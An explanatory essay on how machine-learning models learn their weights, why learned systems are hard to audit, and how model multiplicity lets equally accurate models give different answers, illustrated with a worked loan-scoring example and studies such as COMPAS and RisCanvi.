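# How machine-learning systems reach conclusions from data, and why those conclusions are hard to audit

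## How a system learns from data instead of written rules

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples. Most other software follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Banks use machine learning to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to flag patients whose condition may be getting worse, and some courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Chatbots also rely on machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives.

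Learning produces a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which determine every output and which no person chose. To audit a system is to examine it against a stated standard and answer for the finding. An auditor of ordinary software can begin by reading a rule and asking its author what it was for, but an auditor of a learned system cannot, because no one wrote its numbers as rules. How much this hinders the audit depends largely on how the numbers are set, which is easiest to see in a very small case.

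### One rule written, one rule learned

A lender's credit committee might write a rule to approve anyone who earns at least £30,000 a year and has missed no payments in the last two years. Anyone can read this rule, even if it is a poor one. A rejected applicant can find out which condition she failed and, if she thinks £30,000 is too high, ask the committee why it chose that figure.

The lender could instead collect the files of past borrowers, each with the facts known at the time of the application and a record of how the loan turned out, and have a program search for a formula that predicts the outcomes from the facts. This formula is the model, a function that turns an input (an applicant's details) into an output (a score). People choose the formula's general form and leave blanks for numbers, called weights. Training fills in the weights by repeatedly adjusting them.

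Take a model with two weights:

score = w1 × income index + w2 × postcode index

The income index is 1 for a low income and 2 for a higher one. The postcode index is 1 for an area where people have repaid less well and 2 for one where they have repaid better. The lender has two old files to learn from. The first borrower had 1 on both indices, and the second had 2 on both. Judging by how the loans went, the first should have scored 1 and the second 2. These scores are the targets. Both weights start at 0.

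The program also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the targets. This example uses the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between each borrower's score and target. With both weights at 0, the model gives every borrower a score of 0, so the gaps are 1 and 2 and the loss is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.

Gradient descent now changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The direction comes from the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For w1, the slope is the average, over the two borrowers, of 2 × (score − target) × income index. The first borrower contributes 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2 and the second 2 × (0 − 2) × 2 = −8, so the average is −5. A negative slope means that the loss falls as the weight rises. The program multiplies the slope by the learning rate, a small number that a developer chose beforehand (0.05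 here), and subtracts the result from the old weight, which gives 0 − 0.05 × (−5) = 0.25. Each borrower's two indices are equal, so the same calculation moves w2 to 0.25 as well.

That completes one epoch, which is one pass through the whole set of training examples. The program then repeats the calculation, starting from the new weights.

| | w1 and w2 (each) | Score, first borrower (target 1) | Score, second borrower (target 2) | Loss |
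|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| After pass 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| After pass 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.156 |
| After pass 3 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 0.039 |

Each pass halves each weight's distance from 0.5 and cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value. After ten passes both weights are above 0.499, so the lender's rule is effectively half the income index plus half the postcode index.

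Nobody wrote that rule. No one at the lender decided that an applicant's address should count for as much as her income. A programmer who went through the training program line by line would find the update formula there, and no 0.5. The figure came out of the two files, the starting point and the arithmetic. (Weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted the two files equally well, an instance of what researchers call model multiplicity.)

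The learning rate can determine whether the model reaches the answer at all. For this model, a rate of 0.1 brings the weights to the answer, 0.5, in a single pass. At 0.2 the weights alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely and the loss stays at 2.5, while at any higher rate they move further from the answer with each pass. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the usual textbook rule, which differs slightly from the calculation above because the program updates the weights after every case. Applied to the two borrowers, that rule brings both weights to 0.42 by the end of the first pass, compared with 0.25 for the averaged version, though both versions move toward the same final weights.

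A low loss on the training files is not yet a reason to trust the model with new applicants. Developers hold some examples, called test data, back from training and use them afterwards to estimate how the model will perform on new cases. Suppose the lender had held back a third file, for a borrower with an income index of 2, a postcode index of 1 and a target of 2. The finished model scores this borrower 1.5, a squared error of 0.25, while the training loss is practically zero. Neither training file showed a case in which income and postcode pointed to different scores. Test data can reveal errors only on the kinds of case they contain, so the lender would have missed this error without a file of that kind.

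### From two weights to billions

The lending score resembles a neuron, the smallest working part of a neural network. Neural networks are the type of model behind today's chatbots and image classifiers. A neuron, as Stein and Raidl define it, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and puts the result through an activation function, which works roughly as a threshold. Developers arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. If each of the 10,000 neurons in a layer takes input from 10,000 others, the layer has 100 million weights. Ten such layers have a billion, and large language models have billions.

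The loop stays the same: the program computes the outputs and the loss, finds the slope for each weight, moves each weight a little, and repeats. Developers find the slopes with an algorithm called backpropagation, which works back from the loss through the layers and yields every slope in one sweep, because working out billions of them one at a time would take far too long. They also feed in the examples in small batches and update the weights after each batch, so one pass through a large data set includes many updates. They draw the starting weights at random from a probability distribution they choose, rather than setting them all to zero.

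The weights depend on one another more in a larger model. Stein and Raidl stress that the slope for any single weight depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and that every update alters the slopes for the rest. This happens to a small degree even in the lending model. If w2 had started at 1 and w1 at 0, both scores would have matched their targets at once and w1 would never have moved. A person can follow such effects on paper with two weights, but no one can give a short account of why one weight among billions ended where it did.

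The other change is in what the weights are attached to. In the lending model, each weight belongs to a named input, so a critic can point to w2 and object to it. In a network, most weights connect one unnamed neuron to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of image models, in which early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine those into patterns such as faces or objects. Training produces these intermediate features without a programmer specifying them. Researchers may therefore not know which patterns a finished model uses or how training led to them, and philosophers treat these two gaps as separate kinds of opacity.

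Size also affects who can repeat the process. A person can work through the lending example with a pencil in a few minutes. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, by the same report's estimate, so almost no outside examiner can afford to repeat the training run.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word or a fragment of one. Developers train it in stages. Each later stage starts with the weights from the previous one but uses different data and a different source for the target.

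In the first stage, pre-training, developers assemble a very large body of text, usually from web crawls, books and articles (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026), and train the network to predict each word from the words before it. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the word that actually comes next. If a document reads "the bank refused the loan", then "loan" is the target for the four words before it, and the loss is high if the model gave "loan" a low probability. This trains the network to continue text, which is not the same as answering questions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that such a model may follow a question with another question, since questions in its training data often follow one another.

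Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. It is still next-word training, but on a smaller, more selective body of text made up of dialogues in which a user asks for something and an assistant answers well. The people who write or choose these dialogues strongly influence how the finished product behaves. But they do so through examples, much as the lender's old files did, so it remains uncertain how the model will handle a request unlike any of the examples.

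The next stage is reinforcement learning, most often from human feedback. People rank the model's outputs, because there is no correct next word to compare them with, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to reproduce those rankings. The language model then produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization, adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers also use rewards that need no human judge, for instance when a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem.

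When a reward model is used, the standard of success is also learned in training. The raters gave their preferences between particular answers, and nobody wrote down the general rule that the reward model drew from them. A developer who wants to explain why a chatbot prefers one sort of answer therefore has to account for two learned functions, the chatbot and the reward model. The raters judge text, and *Who Put the I in AI?* notes that no one checks the model's internal states at any point in this work or has the access needed to do so.

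These later stages, called post-training, used to be a minor final step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from larger models alone. The model uses this extra computation to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer.

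### What "iterative" can mean

Descriptions of AI often call the process iterative, and the word covers activities that involve people to different degrees.

Training repeats the loop from the worked example without human judgement. A log of it would list weights and losses, but no decision that a person made at, say, step 40,000 and could later defend.

Stein and Raidl write that if a model does well on the test data, developers accept it and usually deploy it, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again, perhaps with a different type of model. People make choices in every round, and they could record what they tried and why they stopped. Developers who keep reusing the same test data will eventually select a model that suits those data in particular, and the test result will then overstate how well the model performs on new data. The usual remedy is to set aside another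 group of examples and leave it untouched until the adjustments are finished.

Developers may also retrain a system after its release. A lender may retrain its model each year on newer loans, and a chatbot company may release a new version every few months. The new version has different weights, so a finding about the old one may not apply to it.

Most deployed models do not change between such updates, although many people believe that they learn from everyone they deal with. A chatbot can refer to something a user wrote ten minutes earlier because the software feeds the whole conversation back in as input, without changing the weights. The company may separately store the conversation and train a later version on it. Some advertising and recommendation systems, however, update on fresh data more or less continuously. An auditor who has the version that was in use on the day of a decision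 can run the same case through it again, allowing for any randomness the developer built in. If the operator has overwritten the old weights, the auditor can no longer rerun the case.

### What people still decide

A learned rule still reflects human choices, starting with the choice of data. The lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so the model learns nothing about how those it turned away would have done. If past loan officers turned people away for bad reasons, the files will reflect that too.

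People also choose the target, the outcome the system learns to predict. Targets that sound alike can rate the same borrower differently. Someone who pays late fees for years rates badly if the target is "repaid in full within two years" but well if it is "made money for the lender."

The choice of loss is partly a value judgement. Mean squared error counts a gap of 2 as four times as bad as a gap of 1, which is why the second borrower made up four fifths of the loss at the start of the worked example. It also treats a score that is too high the same as one that is too low by the same amount. If the score is too high, the lender may lose money, and if it is too low, a sound applicant may go without a loan. There is no mathematical reason to count those two errors as equally bad.

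The architecture, meaning the form of the model before training sets the weights, limits what the model can learn. A plain weighted sum of income and debt cannot make income matter less for people with heavy debts, no matter how many files the lender collects. Developers also set the learning rate, the batch size and the method for drawing the starting weights. Stein and Raidl report that there are few principled guidelines for these settings and that developers often start with a guess and improve it by trial and error.

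People made all of these decisions, which matters for accountability. Somebody chose to put postcode into the formula, even if the lender can truthfully say that nobody set its weight at 0.5.

### Samuel's checkers player and Turing's pupil

Since the beginnings of the field, people have set the task and left a program to fill in the numbers. Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program for the IBM 704 that looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting board positions with a weighted sum, the same kind of formula as the lending score. Samuel supplied 38 candidate terms, including mobility and control of the centre. The program selected 16 of them and determined whether each should count for or against a player, and by how much.

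The program did this partly by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. After each move, it compared an earlier position's score with the score that further look-ahead now gave. If the earlier score had been too low, the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised it, and if too high, to the terms that had lowered it. This procedure was cruder than gradient descent and at first unsteady. In an initial series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed. Samuel then made the adjustments more cautious and began a new series. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the heaviest learned term combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel claimed that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person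 who wrote the program.

Samuel did not let the program change the weight on piece advantage. He made an advantage in pieces count in a player's favour because the sign of that weight defined the task. He wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and only get better at that. This is another example of a person choosing the target, and the learning procedure cannot detect a wrong choice.

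People often credit Samuel with defining machine learning as the field that lets computers learn "without being explicitly programmed". The phrase does not appear in the 1959 paper and may be someone's later paraphrase. In the paper, he came closest when he hoped that learning from experience would eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". In a 1962 essay, quoted in the blog post *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), he came closer to the modern idea by calling for an automatic way to test how well the current weights perform and a mechanism that alters them to improve the result.

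A checkers player could still have read Samuel's finished formula, because Samuel had defined every term in it. He knew of another approach, a randomly connected network that would learn its behaviour through reward and punishment, and thought it should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He set it aside because the networks anyone could build in 1959 were far too small. Later developers took that approach and gave up the list of defined terms.

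Alan Turing had written about the consequence nine years before Samuel, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He first wanted the question to cover machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because the building method was largely experimental. He could not find a definition that met all his conditions, however, and limited the question to digital computers. His pages on learning machines are better evidence of what he expected. He proposed writing a simple program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. To the objection that a machine's rules cannot change, he replied that the rules that change in learning are lesser ones, valid only for a time. In the lending example, the update formula would be the permanent rule and the weights the temporary ones. Turing thought that the teacher of such a machine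 "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if he could predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with using a computer for ordinary calculation, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

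## What it means to call a learned system opaque, and what an audit must establish

Turing's imagined teacher could partly predict what the machine would do while knowing little about what went on inside it. Philosophers call this opacity, and writers on machine learning have borrowed a definition of it from the study of computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to that person if human nature makes it impossible to know them all.

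Under this definition, a process can be opaque to a loan applicant and clear to the lender's engineer, or opaque this year and clear the next. The definition also depends heavily on the word "relevant". One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count. Stein and Raidl observe that writers on computer simulation often leave the term vague. A narrow reading covers only the steps of the computation, while a broad one also includes earlier human choices, such as the settings. A record of the lender's meetings could therefore reduce opacity only in the broad sense.

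### One refusal and three obstacles to understanding it

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* traces opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how the model calculates and how people reason. Each needs a different remedy.

Training on two old files gave the lender the formula score = 0.5 × income index + 0.5 × postcode index. Suppose the lender approves scores of 1.75 and above. An applicant with an income index of 2 and a postcode index of 1 scores 1.5, so the lender turns her down.

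If the lender keeps the formula secret, the remedy is to disclose it. The applicant can then see that a postcode index of 2 would have given her a score of 2 and the loan. Even simple tools can be kept secret. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* examines a proprietary tool that criminal justice professionals use to assess offenders. Only its developers have unrestricted access to its workings. The algorithm may be simple enough to understand, but outsiders don't know whether it is.

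Now suppose the lender sends her the source code and a file of weights. If she cannot read code, she still does not know why the lender turned her down. She needs an adviser who can read it, and with this formula the adviser would need only minutes.

Neither remedy is enough if the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network that reads three years of bank statements. The lender can hand over everything, and the adviser can rerun the application, get the same score and check any single multiplication, but she still may not be able to say what in the statements led to the refusal. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), quotes Burrell's description of this as a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and human-scale reasoning. High-dimensional means that the calculation combines a large number of quantities. Few of them correspond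 to anything a person would give as a reason. The lender could go back to a simpler model, or an auditor could experiment on the network to find out what it responds to.

The blog post *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls this mismatch a variant of Humphreys's opacity, and recommends that any policy addressing a particular opacity consider its source. Otherwise a regulator may order disclosure when the applicant needed an expert, or pay for experts who are never shown the formula.

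### The rule, the code and the run

Creel asks what skilled people with full access may still not know, setting aside secrecy and lack of skill. She also rejects the idea, which she finds in Humphreys, that speed makes a computation opaque. A computer does even simple sums too fast for anyone to follow, but a person can inspect them afterwards.

She answers by distinguishing three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules for turning an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

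An auditor can establish one of these without the others. Suppose the lender had raised the applicant's postcode index from 1 to 2 a month before she applied, but the computer that handled her application still used the old table. The formula is what the lender intended and the code carries it out correctly, but the refusal was a mistake. An auditor who studied only the formula and the code would miss it.

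Creel adds that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Developers of a large network know the first in detail, since they wrote or chose it, but may know very little about the second. Ordinary software can be unclear too. Creel cites climate models in which programmers have added patch after patch to make the parts work together, with no theoretical reason for them, until nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole program follows.

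### Does training have to be opaque?

People can know a learning algorithm without understanding what happens when it runs. Stein and Raidl call this gap learning opacity. They distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is not knowing which patterns a finished model uses. Their evidence is that training repeatedly surprises the people who control every part of it. In "grokking", for example, a network suddenly begins to do well on new cases long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers trying to explain this have the code, the data and the settings, so secrecy cannot be the cause of the opacity.

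Stein and Raidl look for the cause in dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time from a starting point, under a fixed rule and outside conditions. In training, the state is the full set of weights, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the outside conditions are the training data. They argue that training shares three properties with complex systems in nature.

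One is sensitivity to initial conditions. They illustrate this with the logistic map, a formula from population biology that computes each value from the previous value x as 4x(1 − x). A start of 0.51 gives a tenth value of about 0.530, while a start of 0.52 gives about 0.996. For neural networks, they point to the probability distribution from which developers draw the starting weights, since changing one setting of that distribution can determine whether training succeeds.

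Another is feedback, since the weights keep altering one another's updates. This may be one reason researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of how individual weights move in realistic networks. They therefore generalise from experiments, which exposes them to the usual weaknesses of statistical work. Stein and Raidl mention experiments that favour the result the researchers hoped for, poorly defined concepts, and tests whose assumptions rarely hold.

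The remaining property is sensitivity to context, which here means the training data and their order. Even experts often cannot tell from looking at the data how changing them will affect training.

All three are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would mean a different kind of learning. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may be irreducible", and that it might be unrealistic to look for ways to reduce it other than building interpretable models from the outset.

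That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, partly because of what Stein and Raidl concede. A meteorologist can never measure the atmosphere exactly, and small measurement errors grow, whereas a developer can save every starting weight exactly. Stein and Raidl also accept that the learning algorithm is a fully accurate description of what happens next. They say the developer lacks "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the broad outcome without doing the full calculation. But an auditor studies a training run that has already happened, and she can repeat it with one thing changed and compare the results, if the developer kept the records and someone pays for the computing. Almost no one can meet those conditions for the largest models, though part of the obstacle is money.

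Pragmatic understanding also depends on who is trying to predict the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with Stein and Raidl's claim that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation. Humphreys's definition accounts for this dependence better because it is always relative to a person.

Feedback alone does not make a system opaque either. The two lending weights affect each other too, yet an exact formula, 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), gives their value after n passes. Opacity arises when feedback combines with enormous scale and with activation functions that break the simple proportions. Even then, a coarser description may work where a detailed one fails. Ecologists can describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall without predicting any single hunt. Stein and Raidl recommend looking for a similar level of description for training, which suggests they do not think the case is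 hopeless.

A system can be opaque in how it learns without being opaque in how it makes predictions. Samuel's checkers program learned unsteadily at first, but a player could still read the finished formula. The refused applicant mostly needs to know about the finished model. How training works becomes important to her if the model uses a bad rule and the lender promises that retraining will remove it.

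The argument does establish that a developer can disclose everything about a training run without anyone understanding it. *Seeing without knowing* raises the same doubt about transparency in general, asking whether opening a black box would ever be enough. An audit whose goal is disclosure may therefore collect complete records without reaching any finding.

### Judging the design instead of the mechanism

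In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that critics who worry about a system's mechanism are focusing on the wrong thing. He calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error. People build a system for a purpose and decide when it is good enough to use. An examiner can ask them for the reasons for that decision, regardless of how the weights work.

Kroll says examiners should ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives the developers considered, and why they rejected them. Examiners should also ask whether every alternative would have caused the same harm or only the chosen one, and how the developers know that the system meets its requirements in practice. Engineers in safety-critical fields already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. Kroll calls it malpractice for a developer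 to simply apply a learning program to some data without considering what the result should capture.

Much of this applies to the lending case. The applicant would probably object that the lender counts her address at all, and somebody at the lender decided to include it. She can challenge that decision without knowing how w2 came to be 0.5. *Transparency as design publicity* builds on Kroll's position and argues that the public needs explanations that help it judge whether using a system is justified. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, presupposes that the model's decisions are appropriate. Telling the applicant that a better postcode would have got her the loan does not address whether the lender should consider postcodes.

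Kroll's approach relies on records, though, and he acknowledges that the people who need them for a review generally cannot get them. He also says it is "remarkably common" for systems that significantly affect people to be developed with poor documentation. Calling this malpractice identifies who is to blame but doesn't give auditors the records they need.

Models also learn criteria that no designer considered. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers, and says that reviewers should reject it because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Reviewers can do that easily if "quality of clothing" is a named input. If the model takes in a video interview, they would first have to discover that clothing affects the score, which the design documents would not mention. Kroll expects validation to catch such faults, but that depends on someone thinking to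 test for clothing.

### How much of the secrecy is deliberate

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, also think people overstate technical opacity. An operator can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data and its key design parameters. They are more concerned about operators who choose secrecy and justify it by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system.

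A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf pursues their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg treat those who make consequential decisions as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. A lender may hide its formula because rivals would copy it or because the formula is bad, and an outsider cannot tell which. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which an operator can reveal without exposing its method. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the law should presume that the operator must disclose more, unless the operator can rebut that presumption. The operator could disclose material to a regulator without revealing it to competitors. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, likewise favours full transparency for oversight bodies but, at least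 for now, not for the general public.

This is a good answer to an operator who says that a neural network leaves nothing to disclose. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why a network produced a particular output, because a description of the training data does not show which patterns the network learned.

The proposal also works only if someone can count the errors. The lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so its error figures may omit the mistakes that hurt applicants. It could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of people below the cut-off, at some cost. A regulator that relies on error rates might have to require something like this.

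### Opaque people and reliable machines

Defenders of automated decisions often reply that loan officers are opaque too. Kroll similarly argues that we do not understand how humans make decisions, and that we often accept justifications from them that have little to do with how they reached the result. If a bank accepts such justifications from its staff, demanding an account of every weight in a model seems to be a double standard.

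The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands an account of every step. But a manager can question a loan officer, hold her to the reasons she gave and discipline her if they were bad. A model can't be disciplined, so some person has to answer for it. A biased model can also affect more applicants than one prejudiced officer, because a lender may run it in every branch. In one respect a model is easier to examine, since an auditor can submit the same application twice with only the postcode changed. That would hardly work with an officer who remembers the first copy. These differences are a reason to ask for different evidence about models than about people, but not for less.

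A separate defence of opaque systems appeals to their reliability. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that about thirty years ago Humphreys saw a parallel between neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which work by repeated random sampling. Physicists used some of those simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. ESADE (2024) notes in a policy brief on regulating AI that computational techniques with no theoretical grounding can outperform existing practice in medicine. Sarkar goes further in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, arguing that models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect.

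Creel agrees that a record of success counts, but she thinks scientists also need transparency to explain what they find and to detect artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the system. Often they have no other way to check a computed result. She gives the example of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who considered using neural networks to help decide which particle collisions to keep. The sorting procedure keeps only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. If a network wrongly threw out an interesting type of event, its record of success would not show this, since nobody can go back and study what it discarded. Similarly, the lender cannot find out whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

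A measured error rate also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Kroll points to "concept drift", in which changes in the world invalidate assumptions built into older data. ESADE reports that regulators and civic groups increasingly ask whether a system should have to be scrutable before it is deployed, because organisations may not fully control a system they cannot see into.

Reliability is probably enough when the operator soon learns whether each output was right and mistakes do little harm. This is true of a network that reads handwritten addresses on parcels, but lending meets neither condition.

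### Four questions for an auditor

Much of this disagreement arises because the parties are asking different questions. An auditor may have to answer four questions, which call for different kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal calculations.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
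| How often does the system err? | Black-box access, and cases whose correct answers are known |
| For whom does it err? | The same, and each person's group |
| On what basis did it reach this output? | Black-box access to test the effect of changing an input; white-box access to examine the calculation; the model version and input from that day |
| Who chose and approved it? | Documents and testimony |

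The auditor can measure how often the system errs without understanding the model, but she needs correct answers from an independent source, because black-box access gives her only the model's outputs. She also has to decide what counts as an error, which depends on the target the lender chose.

Error rates can differ widely between groups even when the overall rate is low. Suppose the lender misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants, or 10%. If 900 applicants belong to one group and 100 to another, the lender could have misjudged 45 people in the larger group (5%) and 55 in the smaller (55%). The auditor can calculate these rates only if she knows each applicant's group, which many operators never collect. She should also count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals.

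Technical opacity hinders an audit most when the auditor tries to establish the basis of an output. With black-box access, she can change the postcode and see whether the score changes. This shows whether postcode made a difference in that case, but she could try thousands of other changes without finding the one that matters. De Laat warns that such testing is labour-intensive and yields limited information. With white-box access, she can see the basis at once if the system is a formula with two weights. For a large network, she gets the complete calculation, but then has to find a description of it that is both accurate and short enough to understand.

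An auditor cannot learn from a model's weights who chose the target, who saw the test results or who approved the release. The auditor also needs the records that Kroll describes, and people who will answer questions about them. De Laat, citing Helen Nissenbaum's work from the 1990s, notes that "many hands" usually design and operate a computer system, which spreads responsibility and makes it hard to assign. If a lender bought its model from a supplier that trained it on a data broker's files, there may be no single person who approved the whole system. Kroll adds that the authorities sometimes fail to act even when they have good audit data.

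## What mathematics shows about models that fit the same data and about testing from outside

An auditor can learn from the lender's records who decided to use postcodes. She won't find a reason there for a postcode weight of exactly 0.5, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit the two old loan files perfectly. Training ended at 0.5 and 0.5 only because both weights started at 0.

### Two perfect models, two answers

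Suppose the developer had started from w1 = 0.8 and w2 = −0.4. These add up to 0.4, which makes both borrowers' scores too low at first, so training raises the weights. Each borrower has the same number on both indices, so every update changes the two weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 1.2. Training ends at w1 = 1.1 and w2 = −0.1.

The original model (half-and-half) and the new one (income-heavy) give the same score to every applicant whose two indices are equal, so the lender could test them on thousands of such applicants without finding a difference. In the table below, the lender approves scores of 1.5 and above and has added a postcode index of 0 for the areas with the worst repayment records.

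| Income index | Postcode index | Half-and-half model (0.5, 0.5) | Income-heavy model (1.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0, refused | 1.0, refused |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0, approved | 2.0, approved |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0, refused | 2.2, approved |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5, approved | 0.9, refused |

Whether the applicant with an income index of 2 and a postcode index of 0 gets a loan depends on the model's starting weights, which were set without regard to her. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which several models fit the data equally well but disagree on individual cases.

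More data could narrow the choice to one formula here. The income-heavy model scores the borrower in the held-back test file (indices of 2 and 1, target 2) at 2.1, much closer to the target than the half-and-half model's 1.5. If the lender adds that borrower to the training data, only the weights 1 and 0 fit all three borrowers. Real loan data seldom leave only one formula that fits best, because repayment also depends on illness, divorce and other events that no application form records. Every formula therefore makes some mistakes, and many different formulas make about the same number of them.

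The lender could also rule out models on principle, for example by banning negative weights. This would exclude the income-heavy model, which lowers an applicant's score slightly when her area's repayment record improves, a result that makes no sense. But the ban would still allow a model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which refuses the applicant, and one with weights of 1 and 0, which approves her.

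### How many people the choice affects

The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. If a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them, there are about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many may come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman sketched three such formulas that had almost no variables in common. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

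Breiman was mainly worried about science. A researcher who treats one good formula as a description of nature may be describing an accident of model selection. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates the point that researchers would not be able to tell which model generated the data. For a loan applicant, the more pressing problem is that the rival formulas may give her different answers.

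Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to count the people in her position. Both measures use the set of all models of a given type whose error rate is within a small tolerance of the most accurate one's. Later papers, including *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), call this a Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the operator replaced its model with one other model from the set.

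The two numbers can differ widely. In a small example from the paper, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and four models each get a different group wrong. All four are 75% accurate, and no model of that type does better. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But every person's prediction depends on the choice of model, so ambiguity is 100%. Adding more people from the same four groups would not break the tie.

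Marx and colleagues then computed both measures for real data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed the prediction for more than 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

They also proved that when only two answers are possible, the discrepancy between two models cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. Models that err on 30% and 31% of cases can disagree on at most 61%. Tasks that nobody can predict well therefore leave the most room for arbitrary answers. Medical results fit this pattern. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance differed on individual patients, and that models with more capacity differed less because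 they were more accurate.

Counting the decisions that differ between models can miss part of the problem, because an operator may use the risk score itself. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, although one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If a lender sets interest rates by risk, that person's loan could cost far more under the second model.

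The most recent evidence from a working system is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tried them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two of these formulas agreed about a person 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo derive an equation by which 78 models that each err on 35% of people might agree only about 54% of the time. In practice, the 78 formulas mostly made the same mistakes, even though their weights varied a great deal.

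All 78 formulas gave the same answer for nearly 70% of those released. At least one formula gave a different answer for the others, roughly 560 people, most of whom had scores near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the formulas produces, since an overestimate harms the prisoner. Compared with the ordinary single models they had trained, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%, which harms public safety.

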